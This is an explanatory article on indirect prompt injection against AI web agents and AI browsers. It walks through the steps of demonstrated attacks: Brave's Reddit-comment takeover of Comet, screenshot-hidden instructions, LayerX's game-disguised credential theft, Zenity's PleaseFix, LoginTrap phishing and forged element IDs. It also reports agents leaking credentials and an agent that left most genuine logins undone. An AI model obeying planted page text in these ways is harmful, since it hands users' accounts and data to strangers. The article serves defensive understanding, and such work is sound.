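# Prompt injection and manipulation of AI agents that browse the web

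## How web agents work and why they can take page text for orders

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts through tools, such as clicking, typing or sending messages, to carry out a user's task. Some web agents, called AI browsers, are built into a browser or a browser extension and can use the accounts the user has logged in to. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model acts on the text as if it were an order. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the text is in outside content, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. An attacker can do this without access to the user's computer, password or conversation.

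Researchers have known about prompt injection since 2022 but have no complete fix. In December 2025 OpenAI, which makes the AI browser ChatGPT Atlas, wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. The difficulty starts with how developers build agents.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text, by predicting what comes next in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that runs a loop. Modern web agents typically observe a page, reason about how far the task has got, issue an action, and then observe again, as *MUZZLE* (Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, 2026) describes.

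Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for two at a certain restaurant on Friday at seven, if the evening is free.

1. The software assembles a text. It contains the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools (open a page, click, type, read the calendar, read and send email) and the user's request. This is the beginning of the context window, the single sequence of text the model reads before each step.
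2. The model reads the sequence and produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Here the call is to read Friday's calendar.
3. The software runs the call and adds the result to the context window. Friday evening is empty.
4. The model reads the whole sequence again, now slightly longer, and calls for the restaurant's page. The software fetches the page and adds its content too. Usually that means the browser's internal tree of text, buttons and form fields, often with a screenshot.
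5. The model picks out the seven o'clock slot and calls the click tool. The software clicks, the site returns a form, and the loop goes round a few more times until the model has filled in a name and telephone number, read the confirmation and reported back to the user.

In step 4, the software may well add everything on the page to the context window, including the opening hours, customer reviews, any white text on a white background, and comments in the page's code that browsers don't display. All of this text can affect what the model does next. The agent's actions have to depend on page text, because otherwise it could not find the seven o'clock slot.

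An ordinary chatbot can also read a malicious page, but it has fewer ways to do harm. Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a plain model takes one input and returns one output, while an agent keeps memory between sessions, plans over many steps and can use tools, which may include a payment service. An instruction stored in an agent's memory can take effect weeks later, during a task unrelated to the page it came from.

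### Why the model cannot reliably tell orders from data

Developers label each stretch of text in the context window with a role that identifies its source: system (the developer), user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. In the booking example, the restaurant's page and the calendar entries both have the tool role. The roles also rank the text by authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes tool text as content that the model is meant to take in but never obey.

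The large AI companies write such rankings into the documents that set out how their models should behave. OpenAI's "chain of command" gives every instruction an authority level and settles conflicts between the company, developers and users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells the company's model to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. Anthropic uses the term "principals" for the people whose instructions the model should give weight to, which includes developers and users but not a stranger whose restaurant review the model reads.

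The model has learned in training to prefer some text over other text, and no separate mechanism enforces that preference. Role labels are tokens in the same stream as everything else, and Ye and colleagues found that models judge who wrote a passage largely by how it sounds, even when the label indicates a different source. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes role labels, delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering that does "not create a hard security boundary".

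Prompt injection looks like an older problem, SQL injection, which has a cure. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A careless program inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. The cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

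*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. It was written by David C, a technical director at the centre. A database handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can keep them separate. A language model makes no such distinction and only predicts the next token. Suppose a recruiter's software asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The model receives the request and the hidden line as the same kind of input. Developers can train the model to favour the request, mark the CV as data, or scan it for suspicious wording. David C regards each of these as an attempt to impose a distinction on a technology that does not have one, and thinks it "very possible" that nobody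 will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

Scanning for suspicious wording worked better when attacks were cruder. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a routine follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among the action items, in the same office prose, is a statement that the reader's assistant has full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user made one particular request. The email has no telltale phrase for a filter to catch, so the filter would have to work out that the email is deceptive, usually without knowing anything about the company.

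### Direct and indirect injection

*Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company Preamble privately told OpenAI about the weakness in May 2022, calling it "command injection". The weakness became public that September, when Riley Goodside, a data scientist, asked OpenAI's model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told the model to print a taunt instead, and it did. It did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain such a trick.

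A day later, the programmer Simon Willison named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The same week, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any post about remote work. People soon got it to repeat its own instructions and threaten the president. Willison at first hoped for an equivalent of SQL's parameterised query, which would take instructions and data as separate inputs. Four days after naming the attack, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he didn't know how to stop it reliably. By April 2023 he had come to think that separating the inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models then available.

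In those first cases, the attacker wrote directly to the model or bot. This is direct injection, and it mostly harms the company whose bot misbehaves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named a second kind, indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker and the user are different people. The attacker could plant instructions in material that the user's model would later retrieve, and so reach the user's data and tools remotely.

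They tested it in three settings. The first was a set of mock applications built on OpenAI's models, with invented emails and web pages. In one test, an email containing injected instructions made the model look through the user's address book and forward the instructions to the contacts. In another, the model saved part of the injected text in its notes and was compromised again when a later session read them.

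The second setting was Bing Chat, Microsoft's public chatbot, which could read whatever page was open in the browser. The researchers hid instructions in the code of pages on their own machine, so that the public wouldn't come across them. In one test, the instructions were to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, with no method specified. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans for the day and their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link with the name embedded in the address, so clicking it would have sent the name to the attacker. Text that Bing Chat's filters blocked when a user typed it also got through when it came from a page.

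The third was GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. Instructions planted in a comment in a software package could steer its suggestions, but they were much less effective in larger applications.

Many people have since come to use "prompt injection" for any trick that gets a model to misbehave, including a user talking a chatbot into giving forbidden advice. Willison calls that last case jailbreaking and wants the two terms kept separate, because a developer who confuses them may decide that prompt injection is only an embarrassment for the model's maker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* makes a similar distinction, describing prompt injection as an attack in which a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleads the model.

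### The confused deputy

Security engineers had a name for this sort of failure, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The compiler overwrote the billing records because it had permission to write to that file, even though the customer did not.

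A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its authority. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, but no way to specify which it was using for a given act. He proposed using capabilities, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a key instead of a file name, and they could only give it keys they already had.

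The web agent in the booking example is a deputy in this sense. It can open the user's mailbox because the user can, and it reads a page that anyone may write on. The browser's own protections do little to help. Syros and colleagues note that these protections assume a human user, with human judgment and limited attention, and that an agent can do damage without breaking any of them by taking actions that the browser permits but the user never intended.

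There is some disagreement about how much of the problem the old remedies solve. Quarkslab, a security firm, built a toy medical assistant whose model could fetch patient records by number. A patient who asked for someone else's record got it. Adding a line to the developer's instructions that forbade this stopped direct requests, but a hidden comment in an uploaded web page bypassed it. Quarkslab then changed the tool to check the record number against the logged-in patient, and the attack failed regardless of what the model had read. The firm concludes that the confused deputy is an authorization problem, not an AI problem.

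That seems right for medical records, because no patient should ever see another's file through the assistant, and a fixed rule can enforce this. Web agents are harder to protect because the user does have the right to read their own mail and send it anywhere, so an identity check would not stop the theft. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the deputy can do. He also passes on a rule of thumb that once a model reads text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party.

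### Three conditions for data theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) argues that an agent is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out.

The booking agent has access to private data in the user's mailbox, reads untrusted content such as reviews, and can send data out by opening any web address. Suppose a stranger has left a review on the restaurant's page. Most of it praises the pasta, but at the end the stranger tells AI assistants that a booking requires proof of identity, which they should copy from the user's recent emails and enter on a site whose address is in the review.

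Without access to the mailbox, the model may still follow the instructions in the review, but it has no emails to copy. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in Atlas that limits access in a similar way. The agent can then no longer check the calendar, so the user has to.

Untrusted content is the hardest of the three for a web agent to give up. If the agent used a booking service that returned only a list of free times, with no text written by strangers, it would never receive the false instruction, but it would also no longer be browsing the web.

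To keep stolen data from getting out, a developer can confine the agent to the restaurant's own site and require the user's consent before it sends anything elsewhere. The model may still obey the review and open the emails, but it cannot send them out on its own. Some ways of sending data are easy to miss, though. Willison includes any tool that can request a web address, load an image or show the user a link, because the address itself can contain the stolen text. OpenAI has built a check for ChatGPT that looks for information from the conversation about to go to a third party, and then either asks the user or blocks the transfer.

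Willison says vendors promptly fixed almost all of the dozen or more product flaws on his list, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. The model in such a product may still obey planted text. The three conditions also don't cover every harm, because an agent that cannot send data out can still cancel the user's booking or order the wrong thing. For this reason, OpenAI's engineers use two broader terms. An attacker needs a "source", meaning a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", meaning any ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

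### Four levels of evidence

Reports of attacks on agents range from tests on invented websites to claims of real theft, and headlines rarely make the difference clear. Sorting the reports into four levels helps to distinguish them.

- A laboratory result comes from mock or isolated systems. It shows that an attack can work on a given model and set-up, but not that it gets past the safeguards of a finished product, such as injection detectors and confirmation prompts.
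- A demonstration on a released product shows that an attack got past whatever the vendor had in place that day. It does not show that any criminal has used the attack, or that it still works.
- A sighting in the field means that someone has found planted instructions on public pages or in real messages. It shows that people are trying, but not that any agent obeyed.
- A confirmed loss to a victim shows that an agent's obedience cost a real person or organisation data, money or control. A single case does not show how common such losses are.

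The 44 attacks that Syros and colleagues found in a sealed-off imitation of the web are laboratory results. Greshake and colleagues reported both laboratory results, from mock applications, and a demonstration on a real product, Bing Chat. A later product demonstration, which Willison recorded in 2025, shows all three conditions for theft. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page, and Google's coding tool Antigravity collected passwords and code from the user's workspace and sent them to a malicious site through its own browser. Sightings come from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a search of the public web that found thousands of pages containing planted instructions.

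Writers claim the fourth level too early more often than any other. Rijo calls EchoLeak the "first industrial-scale casualty" of prompt injection. EchoLeak was a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single crafted email extract data from the assistant. The flaw was real and had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, but it would count as a confirmed loss only if someone had also established that an attacker used it to take an organisation's data.

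## Hidden instructions in web pages: Comet and other AI browsers

### The attack on Comet

Comet is an AI browser made by Perplexity, an AI search company. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, published an attack on Comet that needed only a comment on Reddit, a public discussion site, and one click from a user who wanted a summary. Brave was building a similar agent into its own browser, and two of its staff, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib, found the flaw while looking at how other companies had done it. Brave had a clear commercial interest in the finding, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw two days after Brave reported it.

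The demonstration runs as follows, according to Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*.

1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and puts instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user opens the page and clicks Comet's button for summarizing it.
3. Comet sends part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the page's text. The model reads the hidden comment and starts to follow it.
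4. The agent opens the user's account page at Perplexity and reads the email address there.
5. The agent asks to log in to Perplexity with that address, so Perplexity emails the user a one-time code. Because the user is already logged in, the attacker has to get round the existing login. The instructions do this by adding a dot to the end of the site's domain name, which makes the browser treat it as a different domain.
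6. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is also logged in, and reads the code.
7. The agent posts the email address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker can then use the address and the code to take over the Perplexity account. The user does nothing after the first click.

The attack meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. The comment is untrusted content, the mailbox is private data, and Reddit's reply box is a way to send information out. A filter that blocked suspicious destinations would probably have missed the theft, because the agent posted the code on a site the user had chosen to visit. The one-time code gave no protection either, because it proves only that whoever is logging in can read the account owner's mail, which the agent could do.

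Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July 2025, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again. SQ Magazine, however, reported that Perplexity had confirmed a fix after working with Brave. Both accounts could be true if the fix stopped the original demonstration but not every variation on it.

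The demonstration shows that a stranger's comment could hijack Comet as Perplexity released it that summer. Chaikin and Sahib don't name any victims or say how many attempts they made, so we can't tell from their demonstration how often such attacks succeed or reach real users. Estimates of success rates come from repeated tests, including those that vendors run on their own agents.

### Why keeping sites apart does not help

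The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, is a browser rule meant to stop one site from stealing another's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain and port in a web address, which is roughly a site. Under the policy, code from one origin cannot read or change content from another. If a user has a malicious page open in one tab and a bank in the next, the malicious page's code cannot read the account balance or the cookies that keep the user logged in. The policy also applies within a single page. If a news site shows an advertisement in an iframe, a frame that loads a page from elsewhere, the advertisement's code cannot read the article around it.

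The same-origin policy restricts what pages can do, not users. Anyone can copy an account number from their bank's site and paste it into a public forum, because browsers are designed on the assumption that a person who does this means to. In the attack on Comet, the agent opened Gmail with the user's login, as the user might have done, then went back to Reddit and typed what it had read. No code from Reddit ever touched Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" here, along with cross-origin resource sharing, which lets a site allow chosen other sites to read its data.

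The agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and its authority covers every site where the user is logged in.

Browsers also run pages from different sites in separate processes, a protection called site isolation. Lee, Keum and colleagues point out in *Site Isolation is Dead* that web agents often have to work across these boundaries. For example, an agent asked to find a hotel for the dates in a user's calendar has to carry those dates from the calendar site to a hotel site. A browser that blocked all movement of information between sites would stop the Comet attack, but the agent couldn't do this task.

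*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, compares attacks on AI browsers with two older web attacks. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets code to run inside someone else's page. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the browser send a request, such as an order to transfer money, to a site where the user is logged in. Web developers spent years building defences against both. Trail of Bits exploited poor isolation in several AI browsers to produce similar effects, including leaks of data from one site to another.

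### How seven browsers compare

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared what happens in seven products if a prompt injection succeeds, which helps show whether Comet's design was unusually careless. The two University of Washington computer scientists ran their tests in late January and early February 2026 and presented the results that April.

The researchers built harmless test pages. On one page, they wrote that Alice likes cats, and they embedded an iframe from a different domain with text stating that Alice likes horses. They then opened the outer page and asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across the boundary between the two sites. Similar pages tested whether agents could read other tabs, hidden text and passwords. When an agent failed or refused, the researchers tried at least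 three more times in new chats. They counted an ability as present if they saw it once, so the results don't show how often agents do these things.

Another test page contained instructions to type one word into a text box and another into a password box. The researchers asked each agent to carry out whatever the page specified. That request makes the attack easy, because the user has practically told the agent to follow the page's instructions.

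| Product | Read an iframe from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page gave the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only after permission to enter Agent Mode | Only with permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
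| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner succeeded in stealing data through one product, Atlas in Agent Mode. They made a page that contained an iframe from another site and a form that submitted itself once filled in. In the page's text, they instructed the agent to include the iframe's content in any summary and to put the summary in the form. When the user asked for a summary, the agent did both, and the form sent the other site's content to the attacker's server.

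The attack also worked in the other direction, with an iframe stealing data from the page around it. This is probably the greater danger, because plenty of ordinary pages carry advertisements from strangers, which can be loaded in iframes. Stealing sensitive data from an iframe is harder. Sites that hold such data usually block other sites from embedding them, or the browser withholds the login cookies when they are embedded, so an attacker would have trouble getting a bank account to appear in an iframe.

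The study hijacked only one of the four browsers, Atlas, using what Roesner and Kohlbrenner call a simplified injection on their own test sites. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the theft but refused the simple injections, and the researchers did not try to develop better ones. For these three, they conclude that the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

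The differences come partly from what each browser lets its agent do. Firefox AI Mode sends the model the text of the outer page inside a fixed request that the user can see, without indicating that the page has an iframe. Copilot in Edge could read several tabs from different sites without asking permission, but it could not type into a page, so a hijacked Copilot could not fill in an attacker's form. Claude for Chrome had the most power. It is an extension with access to every site, and it could run JavaScript code inside any page or iframe. Like Atlas in Agent Mode, it could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Although the researchers had switched on a setting that lets Claude act without asking, it still asked for confirmation before it followed instructions from an iframe, and then it changed the page outside the iframe.

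The researchers said Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully to their report. OpenAI declined it because it did not contain a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. Perplexity had not replied when the paper came out, and the University of Washington later listed it among the companies that had declined. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the work, and its browser was one of the safer ones, but the test pages and prompts are public, so others can check the result.

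Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome because it can run code. In the paper itself they go further and recommend avoiding AI browsers for now. They also doubt that confirmation prompts will make up for weak isolation, because earlier research found that people who see too many security warnings stop paying attention to them.

### Getting past filters on page text

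If the browser's architecture won't contain a hijacked agent, a vendor can try to stop malicious instructions from reaching the model. The simplest ways are to scan the page's text for suspicious phrases or to remove text that a person could not see. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib described a way around these defenses in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*.

Comet lets a user take a screenshot of a page and ask a question about it. Chaikin and Sahib put instructions into an image on a page, in faint light blue letters on a yellow background that a person would hardly notice. When the user took a screenshot, Comet extracted the words and passed them to the model without separating them from the user's question, and the model treated them as commands. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet used optical character recognition, software that turns pictures of letters into text, but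 could not be sure because Comet's code is not public.

A filter on page text misses these instructions because they exist only as pixels in an image until the browser or the model reads them. The vendor could scan the words after extracting them, which would catch crude attacks but not instructions written in ordinary office prose, like those in the restructuring email used against ChatGPT.

Attackers may not need to hide their instructions. Brave also tested Fellou, a smaller AI browser, which showed some resistance to hidden instructions but treated visible page text as trusted input. The attack worked even if the user only told Fellou to go to a site and didn't ask for a summary, because the browser then sent the site's text to the model along with the request. A person who hands a task to an agent may never look at the page, so visible instructions can go unnoticed too. Brave later released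 details of another injection flaw, in Opera Neon.

Brave told Fellou about its flaw on 20 August 2025 and Perplexity about the screenshot flaw on 1 October, then published both on 21 October. Willison noted at the time that Brave's post left it unclear whether either company had fixed anything. *AI Browsers Exposed*, from the minor news site The Day After AI, describes later changes at Perplexity, including real-time detection of injections and more confirmation prompts for risky actions. In November 2025 Perplexity began to require more explicit approval for actions on sites where the user is logged in. This could stop the Gmail step of the first Comet attack if the user read the prompt and refused.

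Brave's recommendations rely less on recognizing malicious text. The browser should keep the user's request separate from the page's content, and an independent check should compare each action the model proposes with what the user asked for. Sending an email should always require the user's confirmation. Brave also wants agentic browsing kept separate from ordinary browsing, because an agent summarizing a Reddit discussion does not need to open the user's mail. Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations when it released Atlas.

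### A theft presented as a game

Screenshots hide an instruction from the filter and the user. Attackers can also disguise a theft so that the model does not recognize it. The security company LayerX published a test of this approach in June 2026. It calls the approach BioShocking, after a video game whose hero has been brainwashed into obeying a phrase. LayerX reports that it worked on all six products tested, which were five AI browsers and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome.

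The user opens a web page containing a puzzle and asks the agent to play. The first question is two plus two. The agent answers four, and the page marks this as wrong. The agent works out that the game rewards wrong answers and tries five, which the page accepts. The next instruction is to go to another address on the site and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirects the browser to a code repository on GitHub, where the user is logged in through work. The agent copies the login details it finds there and gives them to the attacker to finish the game. None of the six agents objected, and LayerX shows one celebrating its win.

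The login details were in a plain text file that LayerX set up for the test, so nobody lost anything. The redirect could also have led to any other site where the user was logged in.

LayerX says the attack works because the agent comes to believe it is in a fictional world, where its safety rules don't apply. That may be right, but LayerX doesn't describe trying the same redirect and request without the rigged sum, so its test cannot show that the fiction made the difference. The agent might have complied simply because the user had asked it to solve the puzzle, which meant following the page's instructions, or because the redirect made a private repository look like the next stage of the game. LayerX also doesn't say how many times it tried the attack on each browser.

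Reports went to the vendors between October 2025 and January 2026. By June 2026, LayerX listed their responses as follows.

| Product | Reported to vendor | Response, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | 30 October 2025 | No response |
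| Sigma | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a patch, which failed |

LayerX does not date OpenAI's fix, which came some time before publication. LayerX is also the only source for the vendors' responses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* repeated them and said the magazine had contacted the vendors for their side. LayerX benefits commercially from a finding that every browser failed, because it sells protection for companies whose staff use AI browsers. CIO Influence lists Atlas, Comet and Genspark among the products LayerX supports.

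LayerX's first recommendation is that the browser ask the user before an agent reads anything from a logged-in account. In this test, a request to copy data from GitHub would have looked very odd to someone who had only asked the agent to play a game. LayerX also recommends letting users limit which sites an agent can open during a task, which would help even if they approved the request.

### Bugs or intended behaviour

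In August 2026, a year after Brave's first post, the security company Zenity presented a group of attacks on newer products, called PleaseFix, at the Black Hat security conference. In one of them, a user asks Claude in Chrome to summarize recent emails, and one email contains invisible instructions. Zenity used this to take over accounts at Slack, a workplace chat service, and the social network X. The attacker starts a login or password reset, and the agent watches Gmail for the verification code and passes it on, as SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* explains. Comet had done essentially the same thing with the Perplexity code.

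Zenity also attacked Atlas with a comment on X. The user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, and the comment diverts it to the attacker's page. The agent then opens WhatsApp, reads the contact list and sends phishing messages to everyone on it. In a second version, it fills an Amazon basket and changes the delivery address to the attacker's. A safeguard keeps Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so the agent asks Rufus, Amazon's AI assistant, to place the order.

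SecurityWeek reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had patched the issues Zenity found. OpenAI had acknowledged its report in January 2026, and Anthropic had classified the Claude findings as "informative". Zenity also tested Comet, Gemini in Chrome and Edge. Calcalist's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* says that, across all five browsers, some companies issued fixes and others argued that the behaviour was intended.

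The second answer has some merit. An agent that reads a page and then acts on another site is doing what its maker advertised, and no single line of code is at fault. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, agrees that these are design choices but thinks they are bad ones. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) lists a protection that each product gives up. For instance, Atlas breaks the same-origin policy, and Comet opens up the user's files. He argues that vendors instead rely mainly on training the model to behave safely. Zenity sells AI security and announced $125 million in new funding the week of the conference, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who sell no such product, reached much the same view of the architecture. Zenity's attacks are again staged demonstrations, with no count of real victims.

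By then OpenAI had decided to close Atlas. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the company was aiming to close it on 9 August, less than ten months after launch. The stated reason was to combine its products, not security. Agentic browsing moved into the ChatGPT desktop app, which has a built-in browser that can log in to accounts and download files, and a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (MediaPost, 2026) adds that some features were moving to a Chrome extension. LayerX, Zenity and the University of Washington researchers all tested Atlas, so OpenAI's BioShocking fix and the flaws Zenity found may not carry over to the new app.

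## Fake login pages and false page data

Most attacks on AI browsers so far use fake instructions to pull the agent away from the user's task. An attacker can also give the agent false information about a page, so that it does harm while still working on the user's task.

In the restaurant booking, the review that told AI assistants to copy the user's emails was a false order. A false fact might be a notice that only members can book after six, placed above a login button that leads to the attacker's site. The notice gives no command, and a human visitor would find nothing odd in it. *SPA* (2026), a proposed design for securing agents, gives a simpler example in which the agent makes a transfer in exactly the steps the user intended but sends it to a bank account the attacker chose. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that an agent has to read outside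 data to make decisions, so an attacker can influence those decisions even if the model never mistakes data for a command.

### LoginTrap

A login request is a good disguise for an attack because so many sites have one. A login can plausibly come before almost any task, so the attacker doesn't need to know what the user asked for, whereas a false train time works only if the user wants a train.

*LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) turned this into an automated attack. The attacker controls a copy of a website and a fake login page, but knows nothing about the user's task, the model or the agent's software.

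1. The attacker copies a real page and adds a pop-up with a short statement, a login button and a close button. The rest of the page stays the same.
2. A language model summarizes the page, guesses what people use it for, and writes a statement that makes logging in seem necessary to continue.
3. Two models try out the statement on a harmless task. One of them has a reminder to avoid suspicious instructions on web pages. If both choose the login button, the attacker keeps the statement. If not, the program rewrites it and tries again.
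4. The button opens the attacker's login page, which has a description written to match the copied site. The agent fills in the form with personal details that the user gave it.

The pop-up never asks for private data. By the time the agent reaches the form, logging in is already part of its plan.

The researchers copied 80 pages and used 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information. They gave the agents invented personal details and a limit of five steps, started a fresh browser each time, and measured the agents' actions rather than relying on their reports. They first ran the open-source agent Browser-Use with four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On average, the agent clicked the fake login button in 93% of tasks and entered sensitive information in 86%. They then kept GPT-4o and compared Browser-Use with two other agents, LiteWebAgent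 and Skyvern. The attack's success rate averaged 79% and ranged from 68% to 89%. With up to nine attempts per page, Browser-Use gave up data at least once on all 80 pages, whichever model it ran on.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 leaked less than the other two models, apparently because they didn't follow through rather than because they detected the deception. They often clicked the button and then left the form half finished, stopped early or went back to the original task. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) describes a similar effect in its tests of social engineering on real websites. Attacks succeeded less often there than on simple test pages, largely because agents couldn't operate the complicated pages. When those failures were excluded, the success rate was still above 70%. Agents may therefore become more vulnerable to these attacks as they get better at finishing tasks.

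The LoginTrap results come from laboratory tests of agents that were not finished AI browsers. The tests put the agents on pages the attacker already controlled, so the 86% figure does not account for the difficulty of luring an agent to a fake site. Existing defences, including warnings in the agent's instructions and checks on its actions, reduced the leaks but did not stop them. Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) note in *CredLeakBench* that the tests also had no genuine logins for comparison. An agent that filled in every login form would do very badly on LoginTrap, even though filling in the form is the correct behaviour on a genuine site.

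### Genuine logins and newer models

Ahmed and colleagues made that comparison in October 2026. They invented 15 services and paired each phishing case with a genuine one that differed only in where the login details would go. In one part of the test, the user gave the agent a link and asked it to sign in. The seven models leaked information in 20% to 77% of the phishing cases, with Claude Sonnet 5 leaking least. No model failed to submit the form in more than 14% of the genuine cases.

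In another part of the study, the user asked the agent only to sort an inbox. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of these phishing cases, but it took no action on 88% of the genuine requests. The researchers count this inaction as a failure, though an agent asked only to sort mail may be right not to log in anywhere.

The agents rarely checked where a login page was located unless told to. Giving GPT-5-mini the official domain and an instruction to compare it with the link cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%, and it completed more genuine logins. Some of the other leaks were less like phishing, because the domain was correct but the connection was unencrypted. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of those cases, compared with 9.4% of cases where the domain had a one-letter misspelling. Unencrypted connections make up an eighth of the phishing cases in this part of the test but more than a third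 of that model's leaks.

A month later, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported much lower figures for stolen logins. The team rebuilt 363 scam sites, mostly from real ones that people had reported, and ran agents on six recent models. The agents fell for 11% to 35% of the sites, depending on the model. They went ahead with 28% of the scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for login details, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

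ScamWorld and CredLeakBench both tested GPT-5.6 Luna. It fell for 6% of the credential phishing in ScamWorld, but leaked credentials in 50% of the phishing cases in CredLeakBench when the user asked it to sign in. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the gap. In CredLeakBench the user had supplied the link and told the agent to use it, whereas ScamWorld always showed a visible sign of fraud before the final step. Agents seem much less careful with a link from their own user.

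### Forged buttons and forged names

A fake login page can fool people as well as agents. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack that fools only the model, by exploiting how an agent's software turns a page into text.

The software lists the visible parts of a page and gives each a number. On a shopping page, the "Buy Now" button might be number 3 and the "Next Page" button number 7. The software keeps a table, which the model never sees, that matches each number to its button. To click something, the model gives the number and the software looks it up.

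The attacker posts a product review containing a line that looks like an entry in this list, for a "Read More" button with the number 3. When the user asks the agent to summarize the reviews, the model outputs a command to click number 3 to load the rest of the text, and the software clicks the real number 3, which is "Buy Now". Many agents number the parts of a page in order, so the attacker can work out the right number in advance.

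This attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source agent Nanobrowser. Claude asked the user for confirmation first, but its message didn't say which element it would click. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, the only browser that Roesner and Kohlbrenner had hijacked, because Atlas used random identifiers that the attacker couldn't guess.

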